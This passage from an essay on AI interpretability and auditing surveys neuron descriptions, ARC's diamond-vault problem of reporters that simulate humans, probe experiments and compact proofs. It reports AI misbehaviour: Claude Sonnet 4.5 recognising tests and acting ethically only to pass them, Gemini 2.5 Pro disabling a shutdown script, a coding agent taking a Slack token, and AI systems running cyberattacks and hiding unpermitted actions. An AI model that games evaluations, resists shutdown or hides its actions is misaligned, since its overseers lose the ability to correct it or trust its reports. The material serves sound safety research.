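Fifteen words per neuron may also be too few. In Qwen3 and many other recent models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and may describe them separately, which would double the list to about 49 million words. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early circuits research, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of the poles in this model have one main function and that 2–4% are not yet understood. Even this optimistic estimate leaves 65,000 to 130,000 poles without a good description.

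A list of parts also leaves out how they work together. A neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream. Qwen3-32B has 2,016 pairs of layers, with about 655 million pairs of neurons in each pair of layers, which makes 1.3 trillion possible direct connections, before counting attention. Most are probably negligible, but if one in a thousand mattered, there would be over a billion to describe. Researchers might shorten the list by grouping neurons into circuits, but it isn't obvious where one circuit ends and another begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field still lacks a clear account of which units of computation a network contains.

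Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, emphasise how far researchers are from this kind of understanding. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained every number in the program and predicted the effect of changing it. Interpretability researchers usually know only that a number has something to do with a topic. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to solving the big problems in AI. Their guess isn't based on any measurement, and it describes the field as of early 2025, before the recent work on neurons.

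A late-2024 study by the research lab Transluce shows both the difficulty of describing model internals and a way round it. The lab studied why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. It had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron and trained another model to summarise the results in English. The summaries linked some of the neurons most active during Llama's answer to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

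Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that anyone could have fixed such a bug in a five-line computer program without months of research. He was right, and this shows how immature the field was. For an auditor, though, it matters more that nobody had to read the other descriptions. People don't read an encyclopaedia from cover to cover either, and 25 million words would be much more useful in searchable form than on paper.

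Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this kind of search for safety work. They had an AI agent based on Claude pick out relevant neurons using each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most, and the words it promoted. They also compared each neuron before and after a model received extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. An auditor can often ignore the neurons that haven't changed. But the comparison requires an earlier version of the model, and it would miss a flaw that version already had.

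In practice, the length of the list of neuron descriptions is the weakest of the sceptics' objections. An auditor who has to consider every neuron could have an AI read the list. At about 1.3 tokens per word, the whole list for Qwen3-32B comes to 32 million tokens, which a language model could read in 32 portions of a million tokens each. AI agents can also write the descriptions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents do this and then tested the results, partly by checking whether a reader could predict from the description when the neuron would be active.

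The auditor would still want to understand the conclusion. An AI could sort the neurons into groups of 1,000 and describe each group in 15 words, giving about 1,640 descriptions that a person could read in under two hours. But a 15-word description of 1,000 neurons has to leave out nearly all the exceptions, which is the same compression problem as before. The auditor could instead trust the AI's judgement, but Scott Alexander's *The Story So Far* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists reasons for caution about models that interpret activations: they are black boxes too, they may miss misbehaviour unlike anything in their training, and they tend to guess when they lack the answer. If the interpreter is a copy of the model under suspicion, its descriptions may be deceptive. It helps if the AI names specific neurons, because the auditor can then switch those off and see what changes.

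Hendrycks and Hiscott object to building an explanation of a model up from its smallest parts. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and Yudkowsky and Soares similarly observe that someone who asks how a car's differential works wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their behaviour even after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the whole matters more than any single component. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to broad properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They still expect auditors to learn something from activations.

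### Concepts people may not have

Higher-level patterns help only if people can recognise them. Google DeepMind scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that a model's operations may not rest on a neat set of human concepts. Cammarata thinks the model's own neurons are readable without an autoencoder, so he would attribute the poor result to the tool. The DeepMind result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

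The most careful account of the worry is in an older report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI has a predictor, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a perfect fake, so that the video still looks fine. Yet to predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its activations.

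To get at this hidden information, the owners train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. They train it on cases in which people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it will also be accurate in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, finds where the predictor represents the diamond and translates that into an answer. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe. Here is how they would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?".

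| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training examples all resemble the first two rows, because nobody can label the third kind correctly. Both reporters have the same loss on the training examples, so training does not favour the honest one. If the labellers make any mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

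Better data would catch some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all. For instance, a person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the result, which would catch a reporter that imitates a naive observer. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person might invent, would pass this test and then fail when the AI used a trick that depended on physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants teach people the missing science, but training an AI to explain that knowledge might take far more resources than training the original predictor to acquire it.

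Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. This might favour the translator if the predictor used human concepts, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas the translator only has to locate certain facts in the predictor. But suppose the predictor represents the vault atom by atom. To answer a question about the diamond, the translator must then contain a rule for recognising diamonds among atoms. The further the predictor's concepts are from human ones, the larger the translator gets, while the simulator stays the same size. Eventually the simulator is simpler, and the penalty selects the wrong reporter.

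ARC calls this difference between the two sets of concepts an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the things and properties someone uses to describe the world. Atoms are a mild case, because people understand them. Christiano and colleagues worried more about messy internal processes that people wouldn't recognise as concepts, and thought it possible that some reasoning in language models happens in ways that "may not have short explanations".

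The argument also applies to auditors who read activations. Suppose an auditor trains a probe to detect unfair loan refusals, using cases that human reviewers have labelled. The probe may instead learn to detect refusals that look unfair to the reviewers. It would then seem to work perfectly on the labelled cases but miss unfairness that the reviewers can't see.

Christiano and colleagues looked for any conceivable case where a method would fail, so their argument doesn't show that real training usually produces simulators. They also thought some remedies deserved more work. For example, a penalty on computing time might favour the translator, which can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of cases with identical videos, with the diamond safe in only one. A human simulator must give the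 same answer to both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers respond to what is really happening. But a reporter might still respond to some irrelevant difference between the cases, so the reward alone wouldn't make its answers true.

The vault example also suggests a reply to the sceptics. The vault's owners don't need to understand the predictor's physics or the thief's method. They could reject the plan if the predictor honestly answered "no" when asked whether the diamond would be safe. Likewise, an auditor might learn that a coding agent had represented a token as off limits, even if the auditor couldn't follow the rest of the agent's reasoning. This kind of audit depends on whether a few important human concepts have reliable counterparts in the model, even if thousands of its other concepts are foreign to humans.

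In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that some concepts must have such counterparts. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some data but may explain it with different concepts. One agent's concept must have a counterpart in the other's if an observer who knows the concept can learn nothing more about one part of the data from a separate part, and if each part is enough to work the concept out. For example, after 2,000 flips of a coin, either half of the results reveals the coin's bias almost exactly, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one half from the other. Any agent whose concepts account for what the two halves have in common must therefore have information equivalent to the bias. The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

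Many everyday concepts plausibly come close to meeting these conditions, because ordinary objects leave evidence in many places. But in the perfect fake, someone has removed the evidence from the video. The theorem assumes that both agents predict equally well, and an AI that predicts better than people may do so by using distinctions people have never drawn. It also doesn't guarantee a short translation, which ARC's simplicity penalty would need.

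Whether a model's internals fit human concepts may therefore depend on the subject it is reasoning about. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a more capable AI would have little reason to replace concepts such as "dog" or "table", since there may be no better way of telling which things are dogs. It would have more reason to replace theoretical concepts, since people keep replacing their own physics with something more useful. The essay also expects AI systems to invent specialised concepts for particular activities, much as people invented the pawn for chess. Researchers have since searched a chess program for ideas that human players lack. On this view, someone auditing an AI's loan decisions would mostly find familiar concepts such as debt and income, while someone auditing an AI that does advanced science would find many more concepts that have no human name.

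## The case that partial readings are enough

Many safety researchers think auditors can use a model's internals without first settling how much of the model people could ever describe. They want answers to particular questions, such as whether a model has detected that it is being tested, and they will accept a rough method if it helps. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has argued for this view at length.

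Nanda once hoped for a full account of how models think. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, reported after an interview recorded in July 2025 that Nanda now considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". Two months before the interview, Nanda (2025) had argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current research won't produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligent system, through interpretability or any other method. Interpretability tools make mistakes, and researchers usually have no independent record of what a model was thinking to check them against. If a search finds no deception, the tools may have missed it.

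Behavioural tests can fail too, because a capable enough model can get round them. Some people conclude that only interpretability can catch a deceptive AI. Nanda objects that interpretability doesn't meet the standard they set for behavioural tests. He would use both, along with other defences such as honeypots, which are situations set up to tempt a model into revealing its intentions.

Layers of defence can catch more together than any of them does alone. Suppose a monitor that reads a coding agent's transcripts catches 90% of serious misconduct, so it misses 100 cases in 1,000. Adding a check on the activations that catches 80% of misconduct would leave only 20 cases undetected, provided it does as well on the cases the monitor missed as on others. If both tend to fail on the same cases, the second layer adds much less.

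### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

DeepMind's doubts about the ambitious programme came partly from an experiment it published in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that people outside interpretability cared about. They chose detecting harmful intent, which means judging from a message whether the user wants help to do harm.

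The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Their baseline was a linear probe, which takes the activations x from one layer and computes a single score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training on labelled messages sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful messages score high. The competing probes each used only a few of the autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. The researchers expected these sparse probes to do worse on familiar kinds of message but better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

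They trained the probes on 4,046 messages drawn from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some dangerous-looking messages into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 messages came from different collections and used tricks absent from the training data, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

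The linear probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful message a higher score than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training messages and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, and they did well on new messages of the same kinds. The researchers had expected them to do better than the linear probe on the unfamiliar messages, but they did distinctly worse. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

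Another test showed that the autoencoder was part of the problem, because it had lost some of the model's information about harmful intent. The researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. The probe's performance fell by only 0.002 on new messages of familiar kinds, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether this loss of information was the whole explanation. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have done poorly.

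The autoencoder did help the researchers clean their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a linear probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, so the linear probe's success depended partly on the autoencoder, even though the probe performed better. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could uncover such problems about as well.

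This result alone wouldn't have made Smith and colleagues change direction, but other groups were also getting poor results when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge, so DeepMind moved its effort elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that an auditor with a specific question and plenty of labelled examples should start with a linear probe. It is much weaker evidence about what to do without examples, and the probe's weights don't show how the model recognises harmful intent.

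### Working rules

By December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed with how little the ambitious work, including their own, had achieved. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models acting in complicated environments and reasoning at length. The coding agent that took the Slack token is an example.

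They used an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic carried out before releasing the model in 2025, to illustrate their approach. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found a direction v in the activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted some multiple of it as the model ran:

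x → x − αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. With the awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Its true rate of misbehaviour may differ, because some awareness remained and the edit may have had side effects. But the result showed that the 0% figure was unreliable. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test to show this. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than this simple edit.

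Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers first choose a goal that matters for safety and then find a proxy task, a smaller problem on which they can measure progress towards that goal. They regret not doing this in 2024, when they spent much of the year on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations with few features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much was enough or what an improvement would make possible.

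The best proxy tasks have an answer that somebody can check. For instance, one team can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether another team finds it. A researcher who thinks they understand an unwanted behaviour can predict which change to the prompt will stop it, and then try the change. A proxy task can still mislead. If all the lies in a test come with an internal thought like "I should lie now", a detector could get a perfect score by looking for that thought and then miss a model that deceives more subtly.

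Researchers should also try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. Nanda's team followed this rule and explained, without reading any activations, why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The team had given the model a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be switched off. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

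The team's researchers also aim to find out within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and they drop it if it doesn't. In exploratory work, they may follow their curiosity for a fixed period, but then they have to show that what they found helps with a real task.

### Anthropic's change of direction

The shutdown investigation was easy because the model's written reasoning was informative. Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, which is one reason Anthropic has changed its research priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully. Over the past year, the team has put more effort into research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic did so much of the work on full reverse-engineering that its shift is more striking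 than DeepMind's.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI reports similar findings about GPT-6 Astra. These findings make it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Anthropic also has incidents to investigate in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and computer systems, and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking at the time and what in its situation led it to act that way.

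Partial readings suit such investigations well because, as with a single loan refusal, the investigators already know which action they have to explain.

The two companies work somewhat differently. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's team likes to start with a puzzling behaviour and experiment freely until it understands it, often using a measurable task only as a final check. Nanda and colleagues admire the results but doubt that many other researchers could do as well with so little structure. Anthropic is also still doing basic research into how models think and how they generalise from their training.

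### Flaws nobody is looking for

Partial readings can make an auditor more confident that a model is safe, but they can't certify it. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden flaw, and has tools that would find such a flaw 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tools find nothing, then:

chance of a flaw = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4%

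The search has more than halved the risk. But the tools would have to find over 99% of such flaws to bring the risk below 0.1%. Nobody could be sure that they did, because researchers can measure a tool's success only on flaws they know about.

Nanda accepts this limit, but he told 80,000 Hours he thought partial methods could still make people fairly confident that early systems weren't sabotaging them. That confidence may be enough for a company deciding how closely to watch a coding agent, but it would not satisfy a regulator who requires proof that a lending model never uses ethnicity.

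People who still want full reverse-engineering worry most about flaws that nobody has thought of. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse-engineering would help researchers explain known safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in future models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites these hopes as part of the original case for the field. A probe for harmful intent can't identify new kinds of problems, because someone has to name the property and collect examples of it first. Anthropic's researchers could suppress test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 because they already suspected it was the problem.

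Jailbreaks raise a similar difficulty. Amodei points out that developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works. He hopes that looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. A detector trained on known jailbreaks may catch some new ones, as DeepMind's probe did, but its developers can't list the ones it would miss.

Some critics also think that judging research by its immediate usefulness will slow the search for deeper understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that interpretability methods need more resources than simpler methods but have to compete with them on the same tasks, so the methods that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. One reader of DeepMind's post similarly argued that before developing their theories, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how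 those theories would change the world, and that they might have got nowhere if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

DeepMind's team concedes part of this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, and they want some of it to continue. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that a few more should move towards practical problems.

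They also have a good answer to the worry about unknown flaws. A tool can be incomplete and still turn up something unexpected. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still recommends autoencoders for this kind of open-ended search, despite their poor results as detectors. An auditor can therefore use them to look for surprises and train a probe for anything worrying that turns up, but won't know how many surprises are left.

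How much that matters depends partly on how soon anyone could do better. Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, thinks researchers have made models look more tangled than they are. For example, he now believes that an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cars and cats detects a V shape common to both. His post, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attracted much enthusiasm in October 2026. A news report on the debate, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. If Hilton is even roughly right, auditors will have to make do with partial readings for a long time, whichever kind of research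 deserves more support.

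## The case for explanations that computers check and people need not read

Hilton's low estimate of what researchers understand matters less if no person has to understand the model's internals. Hilton's organisation, ARC, wants explanations that a computer can use. An auditor would ask a precise question, such as how often a coding agent will misuse an access token, and a program would use the explanation to work out the answer from the model's weights. The auditor would have to trust the program but would not have to read the explanation. ARC accepts in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

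Supporters of this view accept much of the sceptics' case. If a model consists largely of special cases, or uses concepts that have no human name, the explanation can still include them. The approach also aims to certify how a model behaves on inputs that nobody has tested, which partial readings can't do. But running the model on every possible input would give the same answer, so an explanation is useful only if it avoids most of that computation.

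### Proofs about a very small model

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this saving on a task simple enough to check completely. They trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had a single attention layer, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

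The researchers wanted to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some number b:

b = C(weights) ≤ true accuracy over all inputs

C is a computation on the model's weights. The researchers prove once that C never gives more than the true accuracy for any model of this design, then run C on a particular model. The record of that run makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound b by the true accuracy. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless. Testing every input gives the exact accuracy but is the longest proof.

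The researchers looked for something in between by working out how the models pick the largest number. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 12 times as much as 48. The model then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to the attention they receive, so it nearly always picks the largest. The order of the numbers has little effect.

Gross and colleagues turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies, including the brute-force one. Their cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a model that is right about certain simple sequences must also be right about more varied ones. For example, the proof can cover the sequence 12, 30, 50, 20 by checking only sequences that end in 20, have 50 as their largest number and contain at most one other number from the original, such as 12, 12, 50, 20. The sub-cubic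 proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group, instead of checking each number.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ (1 billion) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ (16,000) |
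| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (8,000) |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 models. The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about its structure. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 more points.

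One refinement used the researchers' understanding of the model to strengthen the guarantee. A proof that takes the worst case of two parts of the computation separately may assume that the same input number is 10 in one part and 50 in the other, which can't happen. The researchers knew which parts barely changed with some of their inputs, so they regrouped the terms before taking the worst case. The guarantee rose from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations. The bounds also tended to be tighter for models that fitted the researchers' simplified account more closely, although even in the clearest case the closeness of fit explained only about 40% of the variation.

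Even the cubic proof is too loose to rule out rare flaws. Its guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on about 787,000 inputs, while the models actually get about 13,000 wrong. A model with a hidden flaw that caused many more errors could easily meet the same guarantee.

The proofs in this study relied on human understanding, but checking them takes only arithmetic. A computer could just as well check a short proof that another program had found, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

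### Why noise spoils short proofs

The models' attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. One pattern in the product (larger numbers get more attention) is about 620 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise, and ignoring it introduces only a small error. To save more work, the researchers tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. The parts they dropped were also small, but they didn't know how those parts would combine, so the proof had to assume the worst case. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

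Suppose 100 leftover effects each push the score of the right answer up or down by 0.1. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1. A proof has to allow for all 100 pushing the same way, which would total 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model is almost certainly right, but the proof fails.

Multiplying out the matrices avoids the problem, but the proof is no longer short. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up across a network. If so, the difficulty will get worse in models with more layers.

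*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes using compact proofs to grade any causal explanation of a model, since better explanations give tighter bounds and shorter proofs. Grading may be their main use for now. Gross and colleagues left models with MLPs and more complex tasks to future work, and Qwen3-32B has nearly four million times as many weights as the models they studied.

### Estimates instead of proofs

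To get around this, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the noise's typical effect instead of its worst possible effect. ARC, which funded their work, has made this its main programme. It studies heuristic arguments, which are structured estimates of a model's behaviour computed from its weights. A heuristic argument treats the parts of a computation as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the 100 leftover effects, it would put the total near zero, give or take 1. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, but ARC expects that someone can then find the missing connection and add it to the argument.

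ARC most wants to estimate the chance of rare, disastrous outputs. Imagine a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent:

chance of catastrophe = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

ARC thinks about three million test runs would be enough for this estimate, because each condition can be measured separately. Observing a catastrophe in testing would take around 10¹⁸ runs. But the estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than estimated.

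ARC therefore insists on what it calls mechanistic estimates, which are made without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a model outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs, while the best available analysis of its structure predicts an average of 0. Sampling alone would suggest that the model nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its prediction to 1 for those 100 inputs but still predicts an average of 0 for the rest. This makes sense for a model that may recognise tests and behave differently in them, though it would seem perverse for an ordinary program.

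ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling. If someone runs a model on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, every type of network has an estimator G that does at least as well in about the same computing time, if it also receives a suitable explanation π:

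expected squared error of G(weights, π) ≤ V/N

The explanation may be about as long as the weights. An explanation that long could contain the answer to a particular question, so ARC requires G to do well on randomly chosen questions about the model. ARC hopes to build π while the model trains, with roughly as much compute as the training takes. ARC expects G to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain so much structure to exploit.

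### Results on random networks

ARC's earlier work on rare outputs, which Hilton describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*, found that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling. The team then turned to simpler networks that it could analyse mathematically. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained MLPs with random weights. They aimed to estimate each network's average output over random inputs without running the network.

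For example, we can calculate a single neuron's average output without running it. If its input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling would take about 340,000 runs to get the typical error down to 0.001.

For a whole network, Wu and colleagues start with the mean and variance of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them. They can do this exactly for weighted sums, but ReLU requires an approximation, and after it the activations no longer follow a bell curve. The method therefore also tracks cumulants, statistics that describe how neurons' activations vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. With cumulants up to order K and n neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so the method works best on wide networks.

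In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's code often runs slower than sampling because nobody has optimised it.

The test on rare events is the most relevant to auditors. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the network outputs 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, and estimated how often it outputs 1. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. For events with a chance of around one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. The same number of test runs would have about a 1% chance of producing even one such event.

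Deeper networks are harder. ARC ran a public contest with the company AIcrowd, whose *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best entries on random 32-layer networks tended to be variations of sampling. For the next round, which closed in October, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give ARC's kind of method a better chance. ARC still strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The contest doesn't refute this, since the principle only requires that a good estimator exists, but it shows that the known alternatives are far from matching sampling in general.

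Trained networks are even harder to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is a way to update the explanation after each step of training. Training can make complicated statistical patterns important, and the present method would ignore them, so it needs guidance about which ones to include. By late 2025, ARC had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained.

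Paul Christiano, who worked on the diamond-in-the-vault report, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. He thinks there is less than a 50% chance that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant, and thinks that if the programme fails, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

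### What an auditor would still need

ARC's method would require unusual access to a model's training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, warns in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that analysing a network with weights scrambled in this way would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to avoid this problem by following the whole of training. An outside evaluator with a few days' access to a finished model could not do that, so the developer would have to build the explanation. ARC's estimator also does not verify the explanation. Anyone with the weights can check a compact proof, but an auditor using ARC's method would need some assurance that the explanation came from a genuine record of training.

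The estimate would also do little to help a rejected loan applicant. It might show that a lender's model rarely refuses people for a forbidden reason, but not why it refused this applicant. ARC has long hoped to detect when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons, which would come closer to auditing a single decision. Winer reports that this work is mostly on hold and that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

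People must also define bad behaviour in terms that a computer can apply, however good the estimates become. Gross and colleagues could state exactly what counts as a right answer because their model only had to find the largest of four numbers, but no formula defines taking an access token without permission. ARC suggests building the catastrophe detector from a team of language models that investigate each output, but it admits that a smarter model could learn to fool them. The program would then accurately estimate how often the detector raises an alarm, which could be far lower than the rate of actual misconduct. Winer considers the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

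## Whether single neurons and features can be described

An auditor could use ARC's estimates to learn how often a model misbehaves, but explaining a loan refusal requires parts of the model that people can describe. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of neurons that researchers thought they could describe rose from about 2% to about 90%. Newer models and better tools explain some of this rise, but researchers also changed what they counted as a good description.

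### The low scores of 2023

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, was an early large-scale attempt to describe single neurons. The researchers used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the passages that activated it most strongly, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what these had in common. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the neuron's activation at every token of further passages, and the researchers compared the guesses with the real values. Cammarata recalls that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. This seems to match a count in the Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, where 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons had descriptions that captured more than half of the variation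 in their activation.

Anthropic's result for neurons was no better. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published later that year in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, a human rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which scored much higher.

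A low score may mean that a neuron has no short description, or only that GPT-4 or the rater failed to find one. But neurons and features differed enough that much of the field turned to autoencoders.

### What sparse autoencoders lose

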